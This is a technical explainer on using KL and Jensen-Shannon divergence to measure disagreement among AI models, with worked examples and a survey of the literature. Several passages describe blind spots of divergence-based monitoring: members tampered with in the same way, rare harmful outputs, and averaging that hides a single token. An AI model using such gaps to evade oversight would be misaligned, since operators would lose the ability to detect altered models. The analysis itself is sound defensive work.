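# Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence between models as a measure of behavioural disagreement

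## What is compared and how the two divergences are defined

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) are measures from information theory of how far probability distributions differ. One use is comparing models. An operator sends the same photograph, document or question to several models, or to several running copies of one model, and compares the probabilities each assigns to the possible answers. Each model or copy is a member, and the members that receive the same input form an ensemble, whether or not anyone combines their answers.

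Much of the appeal of such a comparison is that it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An operator who could never check ten thousand answers a day can still compute whether the members have diverged. A rise in divergence might reveal drift, compromise or contamination. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or behaviour with no attacker involved, as when a hospital replaces its scanners and a diagnostic classifier starts to receive images unlike those in its training set. Compromise is a deliberate, unauthorised alteration of a member. Contamination is training on material that should have been excluded, such as the questions of a test later used to grade the model. Whether a rise in divergence is an early and reliable warning of any of these depends partly on what the divergence measures.

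### Output distributions

Both divergences compare output distributions, which are the probabilities that each model gives to the possible outputs for one input. For a classifier, the possible outputs are a short, fixed list. An image classifier with ten classes returns ten probabilities that sum to one, so two such classifiers are easy to compare class by class.

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand entries or more. These probabilities depend on all the text so far, so two members are comparable at a given step only if the preceding text is the same for both. Once one member has written "Yes" and the other "No", a gap between their next-token distributions may reflect only the difference in preceding text. Two ways to avoid this problem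 are to compare the members at a single fixed position, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and to give every member the same finished text and compare their distributions at each position.

There are too many possible whole answers to list, so the usual method is to sample many answers from each model, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the samples as its probability. If a model answers a question twenty times, and eighteen answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", its estimated distribution over meanings is (0.9, 0.1). The estimate depends on the number of samples and on the rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

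The choice among these levels can change the result completely. Suppose one member opens its reply with "Paris" and another with "The capital is Paris". Their distributions over the first token may be far apart even though their distributions over meanings coincide. A divergence between two language models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outputs were compared.

### Entropy and the KL divergence

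Both divergences build on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a distribution is. For an output distribution P, with y running over the possible outputs,

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where an output with probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals about 1.443 bits. A member that is certain of its output has an entropy of zero. A member that spreads its probability evenly over two outputs has an entropy of 1 bit, and over three outputs 1.585 bits. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, a point that Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, make about their own version of the quantity. A member can have very low entropy and be wrong.

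The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outputs:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged with P's probabilities as weights. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, presented their work as a generalisation of Shannon's definition of information. They were addressing the statistical problem of discrimination, which means deciding which of two populations a set of observations came from. Some of the older names in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence", reflect this origin.

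The discrimination problem also gives the simplest interpretation of the KL divergence. If member A gives three possible outputs the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and member C gives them (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), an observer can use a single answer as evidence of which member produced it. Output 1 is seven times as probable under A as under C, so it gives log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits, of evidence for A. Output 2 is equally probable under both and gives no evidence. Output 3 gives 2.807 bits of evidence for C. If A produces the answers, the average evidence for A is 0.7 × 2.807 − 0.1 × 2.807 = 1.684 bits per answer, which is KL(A ‖ C). Engineers often prefer a second interpretation, in which KL(P ‖ Q) is the average number of extra bits per message needed to encode messages from P with a code designed for Q.

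For language models, the KL divergence between two members' distributions over whole answers equals the sum of their next-token divergences along an answer, averaged over answers sampled from the first member. Averaging over texts from another source gives a different quantity.

KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped. The divergence from A to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is 0.181 bits, but in the opposite direction it is 0.233 bits. Between A and C it is 1.684 bits in both directions, because C is A in reverse. KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an output that P gives a positive probability.

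### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, proposed a family of measures that stay finite. Unlike Kullback's divergences, they do not require absolute continuity, the condition that whatever has positive probability under the first distribution also has positive probability under the second. Lin also gave bounds relating his measures to the probability of wrongly guessing which distribution an observation came from.

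The idea is to compare each distribution with their average instead of with each other. For two members P and Q one forms the midpoint R = (P + Q)/2 and takes

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R).

Swapping P and Q changes nothing, and R gives some probability to everything that either of them allows, so both terms are finite. The step to M members P₁ to P_M is immediate. Let P̄ be their mean distribution, which gives each output the average of the members' probabilities for it. Then

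JSD = (1/M) Σ KL(Pᵢ ‖ P̄),

with the sum running over the members. One can also give the members unequal weights, as long as the same weights go into the mean distribution and into the outer average.

Each KL(Pᵢ ‖ P̄) in the sum is a member term, which shows how much one member contributes to the total. To illustrate these terms, we can add a third member, B, with the same output distribution as A, to the existing members A and C.

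| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Entropy (bits) | Member term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.157 | 0.181 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.157 | 0.181 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.157 | 0.623 |
| Mean distribution | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.485 | |

The JSD is the average of the three member terms, 0.329 bits, and C contributes nearly two thirds of it. The individual terms are worth keeping alongside the average because a member's term and the average can move in opposite directions. If nine members share A's distribution and only one has C's, the mean distribution shifts to (0.64, 0.2, 0.16). The JSD then falls to 0.143 bits, while C's own term rises to 1.223. An operator who watched only the JSD would see less disagreement in the larger ensemble, although C stands out more. The terms do not show which member is right. If somebody had tampered with A and B in the same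 way and left C alone, C would still have the largest term.

Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, call the JSD a true metric, which is not quite correct. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is a metric, but the JSD itself is not. Under a metric, the distance between two points can never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose one member is certain of heads, another is certain of tails, and a third gives each a probability of one half. The JSD between the two certain members is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from the third, which adds up to 0.62 bits. With square roots, the direct distance is 1 and the sum is 1.12, so the requirement is met.

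All of this concerns a single input. The score for a set of inputs is normally the average of the scores on each input. Here too, the order of operations matters. Suppose one member answers "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2, with certainty, and another does the reverse. They disagree completely on both questions, but pooling each member's answers over the two questions before comparing them would give half "yes" and half "no" for each member, and therefore a divergence of zero.

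### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

There is a second way to write the JSD, and it explains most of the measure's popularity with people who work on ensembles. Start from the definition and write out the KL divergences:

JSD = (1/M) Σᵢ Σ Pᵢ(y) log [Pᵢ(y) / P̄(y)].

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the expression splits in two:

JSD = (1/M) Σᵢ Σ Pᵢ(y) log Pᵢ(y) − (1/M) Σᵢ Σ Pᵢ(y) log P̄(y).

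The part before the minus sign is the members' average entropy with its sign reversed. In the part after it, log P̄(y) is the same for every member, so one can average over the members first. The average of the Pᵢ(y) is P̄(y) by definition, which leaves −Σ P̄(y) log P̄(y), the entropy of the mean distribution. Hence

JSD = H(P̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ).

The JSD is the entropy of the mean distribution minus the mean entropy of the members. In the example, that is 1.4855 − 1.1568 = 0.3287 bits, the same value as before. The JSD is never negative because the entropy of the mean distribution is at least the mean entropy of the members. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which gives the divergence the first half of its name. The JSD is zero only if all the members have the same distribution.

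Suppose two ensembles each have three members choosing among three outputs. In the first, every member gives each output a probability of one third. In the second, each member is certain of a different output. Both ensembles have the same mean distribution, one third for each output, with an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the combined answer alone can't distinguish them. The JSD can, because it subtracts the members' mean entropy from the entropy of the mean distribution. In the first ensemble, the members' mean entropy is also 1.585 bits, so the JSD is zero. In the second, their mean entropy is zero, so the JSD is 1.585 bits, all of it due to disagreement. This makes the JSD valuable for monitoring, because a hard or ambiguous question that makes every member uncertain in the same way raises the entropy of the combined answer but does not by itself raise the JSD.

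The JSD is also the mutual information between the output and the identity of the member that produced it, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose someone picks a member at random, each with equal chance, and sends it the input. Let Z be the identity of the member and Y its output. Without knowing Z, the output follows the mean distribution, whose entropy is H(P̄). Once Z is known, the remaining entropy is that of the chosen member, which is (1/M) Σ H(Pᵢ) on average. The mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, which equals the JSD.

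Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much information a single answer gives about which member produced it. In the three-member example, each member starts with a probability of one third. If the answer is output 3, the probability that C produced it rises to 78%. Output 1 lowers it to 7%, and output 2 leaves it at one third because all three members give output 2 the same probability. Averaged over the outputs, uncertainty about the member's identity falls from 1.585 bits to 1.256, a drop of 0.329 bits. If the JSD is zero, no single answer gives any information about which member produced it.

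This reading shows why next-token JSDs do not simply add up to the JSD between whole answers. Each new token is evidence about which model produced the text, so an exact sum would have to update the models' weights after every token, according to the probability each assigned to the text so far. Averaging equal-weight JSDs over the positions of a text gives a usable score, but it is a different quantity from the JSD between whole answers.

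### Pairwise divergence and top-1 disagreement

An alternative is to compare the members in pairs, without the mean distribution. A, B and C form six ordered pairs. The two pairs that involve only A and B have a KL divergence of zero and the other four have 1.684 bits, for an average of 1.123 bits. This is more than three times the JSD of the same ensemble. The average over all nine combinations, including each member's zero divergence from itself, equals the JSD plus the average KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the mean distribution to the members. In the example, that is 0.329 + 0.420 = 0.749 bits. The pairwise average is therefore never smaller than the JSD. Like KL, it can also be infinite, because one infinite pair makes the whole average infinite. A threshold that suits one of these statistics does not suit the other, and a description of a monitoring system that mentions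 only "the KL divergence between models" does not specify which one the system uses.

Top-1 disagreement is the share of inputs on which two members' most probable outputs differ. It is cruder than the JSD but needs less data, because it requires only the final answers. It can miss a large change in probabilities. If one member gives two outputs the probabilities (0.95, 0.05) and another gives them (0.55, 0.45), both choose the same output, so top-1 disagreement is zero, although the JSD is 0.172 bits. Members at (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), however, count as a full disagreement, even though their JSD is only about 0.0003 bits. In principle, the JSD seems better for early warning, since a member's probabilities can shift considerably before its first choice changes. But a statistic sensitive enough to catch small shifts will also respond to harmless ones, and an operator who acts only on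 the final answers may care mainly about changes in first choice.

### From committees of classifiers to neural ensembles

The practice of scoring disagreement among models developed in active learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to reduce the number of labels needed for training. Paying people to label documents is expensive, so the learning program should choose the documents whose labels would help it most. In query by committee, the program trains several classifiers that all fit the labels collected so far, then requests labels for documents on which they disagree. One early measure of disagreement, vote entropy, is the entropy of the classifiers' votes for their most probable class, and it does not account for how confident each vote is.

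McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, used the average KL divergence from each committee member to the mean, which is the JSD. They also estimated how typical each document was of the pool, so that the program would avoid requesting labels for unusual documents. Their method needed less than two-thirds as many labelled examples as earlier query-by-committee approaches. This figure is for the whole method, so it does not show how much the divergence contributed.

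In a more direct test of the JSD, Melville and colleagues trained fifteen classifiers, each on a different random resample of the labelled data. They computed the JSD of the classifiers' outputs for every unlabelled example and picked the next examples to label with probability proportional to that score. They wanted accurate class probabilities, not just correct classes. On twelve two-class data sets, this method gave a significantly lower squared error than random picking on ten and no significant difference on the other two. Compared with a method that scored examples by the variance of the classifiers' probabilities, it did significantly better on nine and worse on two. Earlier work had found the JSD less effective than the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, for improving classification accuracy, but Melville and colleagues found it significantly better for improving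 the probabilities themselves. This bears on the choice between the JSD and top-1 disagreement, because the JSD uses the whole distribution and is most useful when the whole distribution matters.

In active learning, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary label. The consequences are different when an operator reads the same number as a sign that something has gone wrong, as people now do with ensembles of neural networks. Jung and Lau use what they call Jensen-Shannon disagreement within a group of image classifiers to decide which inputs to pass on to specialised models. They treat it as a screening signal, not as proof of correctness. They note that an error or a change in the inputs need not raise it, and that an attack may lead the classifiers to agree confidently on a wrong answer.

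Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) make that limit precise in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, which studies neural networks that learn from synthetic tables of data to make predictions on new ones. They train several such networks independently and track both the JSD among them and the rate at which their top choices differ. They use a classical identity to split the networks' average error, measured as the KL divergence from the ideal prediction to each network's prediction, into two parts. The first is the error of the mean distribution, which all the networks share. The second is the error that averaging removes, which is zero only when the networks agree. Both disagreement scores indicate the second part, but Hülskamp and colleagues describe them as "blind" to the first.

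The three-member example shows that the JSD can miss an error that all the members share. If output 2 is the correct answer, A, B and C each give it a probability of only 0.2, so averaging them does not help. The JSD is 0.329 bits whichever output is correct. If C adopted the distribution of A and B, the JSD would drop to zero, but all three members would still give output 2 a probability of 0.2.

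## Scaling the score and saying what it means

The ensemble of A, B and C has a JSD of 0.329 bits. How large that is depends on the maximum possible for the ensemble. The maximum is 1 bit for two members and 3 bits for eight members choosing among ten classes, so 0.329 bits would be about a third of the maximum for the smaller ensemble and a ninth for the larger one. Many software libraries use natural logarithms, which would give the same score as 0.228 nats.

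### Ceilings

The JSD of M members over K outputs is at most the smaller of log M and log K. This is because the JSD equals the mutual information between an output and the member that produced it, which can't exceed the entropy of either. The entropy is at most log M for the member and log K for the output. In a large ensemble of two-class classifiers, log K is the smaller limit, but for language models it is nearly always log M, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the ensemble has members.

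The JSD may not be able to reach even the smaller of the two bounds. It is highest when every member is certain and the members are spread as evenly as possible over the outputs, and it then equals the entropy of the split. With three members and two outputs, the most even split is two against one, which gives 0.918 bits, not 1. Ten members with three outputs can split four, three and three, which gives 1.571 bits instead of 1.585. The shortfall is small, but an alarm set at 95% of log K would never go off in a three-member ensemble that answers yes or no.

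### Ways of scaling the JSD

Dividing by a ceiling is one of several ways to make scores comparable. These methods give quite different numbers for A, B and C.

| Score | Value for A, B and C | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| JSD in bits | 0.329 | 1.585 |
| JSD divided by log M | 0.207 | 1 |
| JSD divided by the entropy of the mean | 0.221 | 1 |
| JSD divided by the sum of the members' entropies | 0.095 | none |
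| Square root of the JSD in bits | 0.573 | 1.259 |

Divided by log M, the score is the fraction by which a single answer reduces the uncertainty about which member produced it, about a fifth for A, B and C. For a given ensemble, log M is constant, so dividing by it preserves the order of the inputs and scales their average by the same factor. The scaled score is less helpful for comparing ensembles of different sizes. A and C alone score 0.365, and adding B, a duplicate of A, lowers the score to 0.207 even though A and C have not changed.

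Some papers report scaled and unscaled scores together. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human annotators. They divided the entropies by log K, which puts them between 0 and 1, but left the JSD unscaled, so it can reach log 8. Their conclusions rest on rank correlations, which don't change when scores are divided by a constant, but a reader who compared the raw columns would be misled.

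Hülskamp and colleagues define a ratio for their networks, the JSD divided by the entropy of the mean distribution, which gives the share of the combined answer's uncertainty that comes from disagreement. The entropy differs between inputs, so dividing by it can change how they rank. It also changes over time. If the JSD stays constant while all the members become more confident, the entropy falls and the ratio rises, which an operator might mistake for growing disagreement.

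The ratio is least useful when every member is certain. Suppose each of ten members puts all its probability on one of two outputs. The JSD is 0.469 bits if they split nine to one and 1 bit if they split five to five, but the ratio is 1 in both cases because all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If all ten put their probability on the same output, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

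Dividing by the members' own entropies is riskier still. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same text and, at each token, divided the KL divergence (instead of the JSD) by the sum of the two models' entropies. They wanted to find places where the models actively disagree rather than places where both are unsure. This score is 0.728 for A and C. For two members that each give a probability of 0.99 to opposite outputs, it is 40. Raising that probability to 0.999 raises the score to 436, but raises the JSD only from 0.919 to 0.989 bits.

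Most of the highest-scoring tokens that Kempf and colleagues found reflected formatting. For example, one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite opened formulas with two dollar signs where another used one, and each version did so in all twenty of its sampled continuations. Kempf and colleagues suspect that more abstract differences are hard to detect with token-level methods. The divisor may also have contributed, since models follow formatting habits with near certainty, which raises the score.

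A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant to the divisor. Singh and Pakrashi do this when they divide the disagreement between families of classifiers by the disagreement within them. But when the members of each family agree almost perfectly, the constant determines the size of the result. It is usually safer to average the numerator and the divisor over all inputs, then divide once. If one input has a JSD of 0.469 bits and an entropy of 0.469 bits, and another has a JSD of 0.1 bits and an entropy of 3 bits, the average of the two ratios is 0.52, but the ratio of the averages is 0.16.

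Taking the square root of the JSD avoids the problems a divisor can cause. For two models, the root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For small changes, it is roughly proportional to the shift in probabilities, while the JSD grows with the square of the shift. The root preserves the order of inputs in any single list, but it can change the order of averages because averaging the roots gives small values more weight. A JSD of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, so the root enlarges both real and random small changes.

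### From tokens and prompts to one number

For language models, the choice between tokens and whole answers affects the score more than any divisor. The KL divergence over whole answers adds up token by token and so grows with length, whereas the JSD over whole answers approaches its ceiling. Suppose that at every position one member gives two possible tokens the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and another gives them (0.2, 0.8), whatever came before. In bits:

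| Tokens in the answer | KL, whole answers | Sum of per-token JSDs | JSD, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.390 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.781 | 0.935 |
| 20 | 24 | 5.561 | 0.994 |

Total KL divergence can rise simply because the answers are longer. JSD over whole answers can't distinguish small differences from large ones once the answers reach a few hundred tokens, because a pair of models with slightly different styles and a pair with nothing in common will both score close to 1 bit.

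The usual remedy is to divide the score by length. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, did this for ensembles that translate text and transcribe speech, so that they could compare long sentences with short ones. They also point out a problem with estimating the JSD, which they call mutual information, from an ensemble's usual output. An ensemble normally generates answers from the mean distribution, and the token-level JSDs can be averaged along those answers without generating more text. But the JSD over whole answers is an average over texts sampled from each member separately, so this estimate does not converge to it however many answers one samples. The KL divergence from the mean distribution to the members does not have this problem, because it is defined as an average over texts from the mean. Malinin and Gales introduced it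 as a measure of disagreement for that reason and named it reverse mutual information.

Length normalisation can also hide an important disagreement. If two members agree on 199 tokens of an answer and disagree completely on whether the remaining token is "safe" or "unsafe", the average per-token JSD is 0.005 bits.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a few large divergences. Suppose two members have a JSD of 0.01 bits on 980 prompts and 0.9 bits on another 20. Their mean is 0.028 bits, the same as for two members with a JSD of 0.028 bits on every prompt. The 99th percentile is 0.9 bits for the first pair and 0.028 bits for the second. Real divergences can be about this uneven. When Hülskamp and colleagues measured the KL divergence from a near-exact reference prediction to one of their networks, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60 to 66% of the total with 64 rows of example data, and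 over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. These figures are for divergence from a reference, not between two members.

A high quantile helps only if the change affects enough prompts. If only 5 of the thousand prompts differ, instead of 20, the 99th percentile falls back to 0.01 bits and only the maximum still shows the problem. But the maximum depends on a single prompt, so one noisy measurement can set it, and it tends to rise with the number of prompts tested. An operator who expects a broad change can rely on the mean, but one worried about a rare trigger needs the upper tail, measured on the same set of prompts each time.

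### Plain readings of a score

The KL divergence from A to C is the average evidence that an answer from A gives about whether A or C produced it. Here it is 1.684 bits per answer, so an observer reading answers from A gains enough evidence for odds of a hundred to one in favour of A (6.64 bits) after about four answers, on average.

Total variation (TV) relates more directly to behaviour. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two members' output probabilities, which equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. For A and C it is 0.6. If an observer sees a single answer from one of two members, each equally likely to be picked, the best guess about which member produced it is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 80% for A and C.

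In bits, the JSD of two distributions is at most their total variation. There is also a limit in the other direction, which follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result connecting information with errors in guessing:

1 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ JSD ≤ TV,

where h(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. A JSD of 0.1 bits therefore puts the total variation between 0.10 and 0.37, and the best guess is right between 55% and 68% of the time.

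These limits show that a low score does not rule out serious differences, including rare ones. A JSD of 0.01 bits still allows a total variation of almost 0.12, so one member could produce some kind of output, perhaps a harmful one, nearly 12 percentage points more often than the other. If the only difference between two members is a behaviour that one shows in 1% of its answers and the other never shows, the JSD cannot exceed 0.01 bits.

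### Whether the JSD measures a lack of knowledge

Much of the literature treats the JSD as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss. In the standard decomposition, the entropy of the mean distribution is the total uncertainty, the members' average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the JSD is the epistemic part. The Bayesian justification is that if the members are samples from the set of models that remain plausible given the training data, their disagreement reflects what the data leave undetermined.

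Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the measure doesn't fit the concept of epistemic uncertainty. A learner who considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally plausible has an epistemic score of 0.28 bits. A learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails scores 1.00 bit, despite clearly knowing more. The score also depends on where a belief is centred. A learner who places the chance of heads somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.04 bits, while one who places it between 0.45 and 0.85 scores 0.08, although both ranges are equally wide. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the quantity is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

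Their experiments support the same conclusion. When they reduced images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels, the accuracy of ensembles of ten networks collapsed, but the JSD stayed low and almost flat. A defender of the JSD can answer that blurring mainly adds noise, which should raise the entropy of each member's predictions, as it did. The low JSD they found after training on very little data is harder to explain away, because ignorance should have been greatest there.

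Defenders can also say that the coin scores are correct for what they measure, since one toss settles whether the coin has two heads or two tails but reveals little about an unknown bias. Wimmer and colleagues agree, and object only to what the scores are called.

Agreement among models is poor evidence that a question has a clear answer. In Singh and Pakrashi's study, all eight classifiers chose the same class for 50.4% of the images in one data set and 33.5% in another, although the human annotators were divided. In theory, this kind of ambiguity should show up in the individual models' entropies without affecting the JSD. But those entropies correlated only weakly to moderately with human disagreement (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.55), and measures of disagreement between models did only modestly better.

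A different objection, from Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, is that the JSD treats the mean distribution as if it were the true model, although there may be no plausible model that makes the same predictions. Since any member could be the true model, they average the KL divergence from each member to every other. This average equals the JSD plus Malinin and Gales's reverse mutual information. Malinin and Gales had written that only the JSD splits "cleanly" into total and aleatoric uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues say this is mistaken, because the pairwise average also has a matching total, the average cross-entropy between members.

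The algebra supports Schweighofer and colleagues, but the new total is harder to interpret. For A, B and C it is 1.157 + 0.749 = 1.905 bits, which is more than the 1.585-bit entropy of a uniform guess among three outputs. In a later paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that only a comparison with the mean is guaranteed to be finite.

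Neither measure was consistently better in experiments. In the 2023 paper, each score was used to separate ordinary photographs from unfamiliar objects or from unusually hard images, with four ways of building the ensemble. The pairwise average did better in seven of eight comparisons, but the large gains came from ensembles whose members shared most of their weights. For separately trained models, the two scores were practically equal on unfamiliar objects, at 0.718 for the pairwise average and 0.717 for the JSD (0.5 would be chance), and the JSD was ahead on hard images, at 0.890 against 0.880.

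In the later paper's tests with ten separately trained networks, the JSD was slightly better than the pairwise average for deciding which of the ensemble's combined answers to trust. It was also better for choosing useful examples to label in a test on handwritten digits. Neither was especially good for detecting unfamiliar data sets. In 15 of 16 pairings, some measure of total or aleatoric uncertainty beat every measure of disagreement, although disagreement was better for detecting moderate image corruption. An operator with separately trained members therefore has little to gain from using the pairwise average, which can also produce infinite scores.

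Both measures also have a more basic problem. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the mutual-information score, called BALD in active learning, only estimates this part, and that the error can be large.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible contradicts measuring it by mutual information. A hidden coin decides every label in one region of the inputs and has no influence in a second region, where the labels are random. All the training data come from the second region. The mutual information between the coin and a label in the first region is 1 bit. More data from the second region does not lower it, but one label from the first reduces it to zero. One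 could reply that "reducible" means reducible by any data, wherever they come from. Young accepts this as a possible definition but observes that systems that respond to a high score by collecting more of the same data rely on a narrower one, in which "reducible" means reducible by data from the same source.

Disagreement in a real ensemble may not track the mutual information. Networks trained on many problems like Young's would all learn the best available prediction for the unseen region, a probability of one half for each label. Their JSD would then be zero, although the true epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. Young proves a general version of this result and also treats the opposite case, in which networks fit one fixed data set exactly. The variance among these networks is noise from their random starting weights, and a training setting controls its size.

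The Bayesian justification for reading JSD as uncertainty often doesn't apply in monitoring. Identical copies of one model are not samples of the plausible models, and their JSD should be close to zero however little the model knows. Models from different companies differ in data, design and instructions, so their disagreement mixes ignorance with policy and style. In both cases it is safer to read the score as what Wimmer and colleagues call "conflict", which is what an operator looking for an altered member wants to detect. Reading it as uncertainty does most harm when the score is low, because the operator may conclude that the members know the answer.

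## Outputs that one model allows and another rules out

Suppose two models, P and Q, answer questions about medicines. They behave identically except that P recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers and Q never does. The off-support mass, which is the probability that one model gives to outputs that have zero probability under the other, is 0.01. The KL divergence from P to Q is infinite, but their JSD is only 0.005 bits, or 0.5% of its maximum.

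### Deriving the two results

Let z be the dangerous output and e the probability that P assigns outside Q's support. Then P(z) = e, Q(z) = 0, and P(y) = (1 − e)Q(y) for every other output y.

If P gives an output z probability e > 0 and Q gives it probability 0, the term for z in KL(P ‖ Q) is e log(e/0), which is infinite however small e is. Seeing z once proves that the answer came from P rather than Q, so z is infinite evidence for P. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average evidence for P over Q in answers drawn from P, so it is infinite too.

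In the opposite direction, Q never produces z, so only the other outputs count. For each of them the ratio Q(y)/P(y) is 1/(1 − e), which gives

KL(Q ‖ P) = −log(1 − e),

or 0.0145 bits when e is 0.01. This direction registers only that P has slightly less probability left for ordinary answers.

For the JSD, the mean distribution gives z a probability of e/2 and every other output (1 − e/2)Q(y). The entropy of such a distribution is the entropy of the choice between z and the rest, plus the entropy within the rest, weighted by its probability. With h for the entropy of a two-way choice,

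H(P̄) = h(e/2) + (1 − e/2)H(Q),

H(P) = h(e) + (1 − e)H(Q).

The average of H(P) and H(Q) is h(e)/2 + (1 − e/2)H(Q). Subtracting it from H(P̄) removes every H(Q), which leaves

JSD = h(e/2) − h(e)/2.

For small e this is about e/2 bits, or 0.0050 bits when e = 0.01. The result is the same whether Q always gives one answer or chooses among thousands.

The member terms are misleading here. Q's term is 0.0072 bits and P's is 0.0028, so an operator who investigated the member with the larger term would pick Q, which is harmless. Adding a second copy of Q corrects the order, because P's term becomes 0.0063 bits and the term for each copy of Q becomes 0.0048.

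### Smoothing

Smoothing avoids an infinite KL divergence by giving every output a small minimum probability, or floor. If Q gives z a probability of d instead of zero, and scales its other probabilities down to make room, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = e log(e/d) + (1 − e) log[(1 − e)/(1 − d)].

The result is finite, but it depends on d. In bits:

| Off-support mass | KL(P ‖ Q), floor of one in a million | KL(P ‖ Q), floor of one in ten billion | KL(Q ‖ P), no floor | JSD, no floor |
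|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.119 | 0.251 | 0.0145 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 1.524 | 2.853 | 0.152 | 0.0519 |

With e at 0.01, each tenfold cut in the floor adds 0.033 bits. Switching from the higher floor to the lower one raises the divergence about as much as doubling the rate of dangerous answers, which would give 0.257 bits at the higher floor. Two teams with the same models and data can therefore report very different KL divergences if they choose different floors.

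Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, added a constant of this kind. They used a variant of the JSD to compare the probabilities that language models gave to answer options across paraphrases, translations and related questions. When numerical errors made a distribution deterministic, the score could come out infinite, so they added one ten-billionth to every value and rescaled. A JSD cannot be infinite, so the problem was in the computation. The fix was harmless, since the same constant changes the JSD in the example by only about a billionth of a bit. A larger ambiguity is which statistic they computed, because the maximum scores they give, about 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three, match the square root of a JSD in nats rather than the JSD itself.

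The choice of constant matters more in studies that report KL. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model with its compressed version and sets a floor of one in a trillion. That floor would raise the KL divergence in the example to 0.318 bits.

### Where zeros come from

A language model's final step, the softmax, takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so in exact arithmetic no token gets a probability of zero. Zeros come from how software later stores, truncates, reports or samples the probabilities.

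Rounding is the simplest cause of a zero probability. The 16-bit half-precision format has no positive number below about 0.00000006, so a token whose logit is 18 below the most likely token's is stored with a probability of zero. Storing logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, avoids this because the format can represent numbers like −18.

Many systems also truncate the distribution before they sample from it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the kept tokens to sum to 1. Comparing a model with its own truncated version recreates the example, with the full distribution as P, the truncated one as Q and the removed probability as e. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation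 Distance* (2025) proves that the total variation between the two equals the removed probability. With top-p at 0.9, truncation alone can produce a JSD of up to 0.052 bits and an infinite KL divergence of P from Q.

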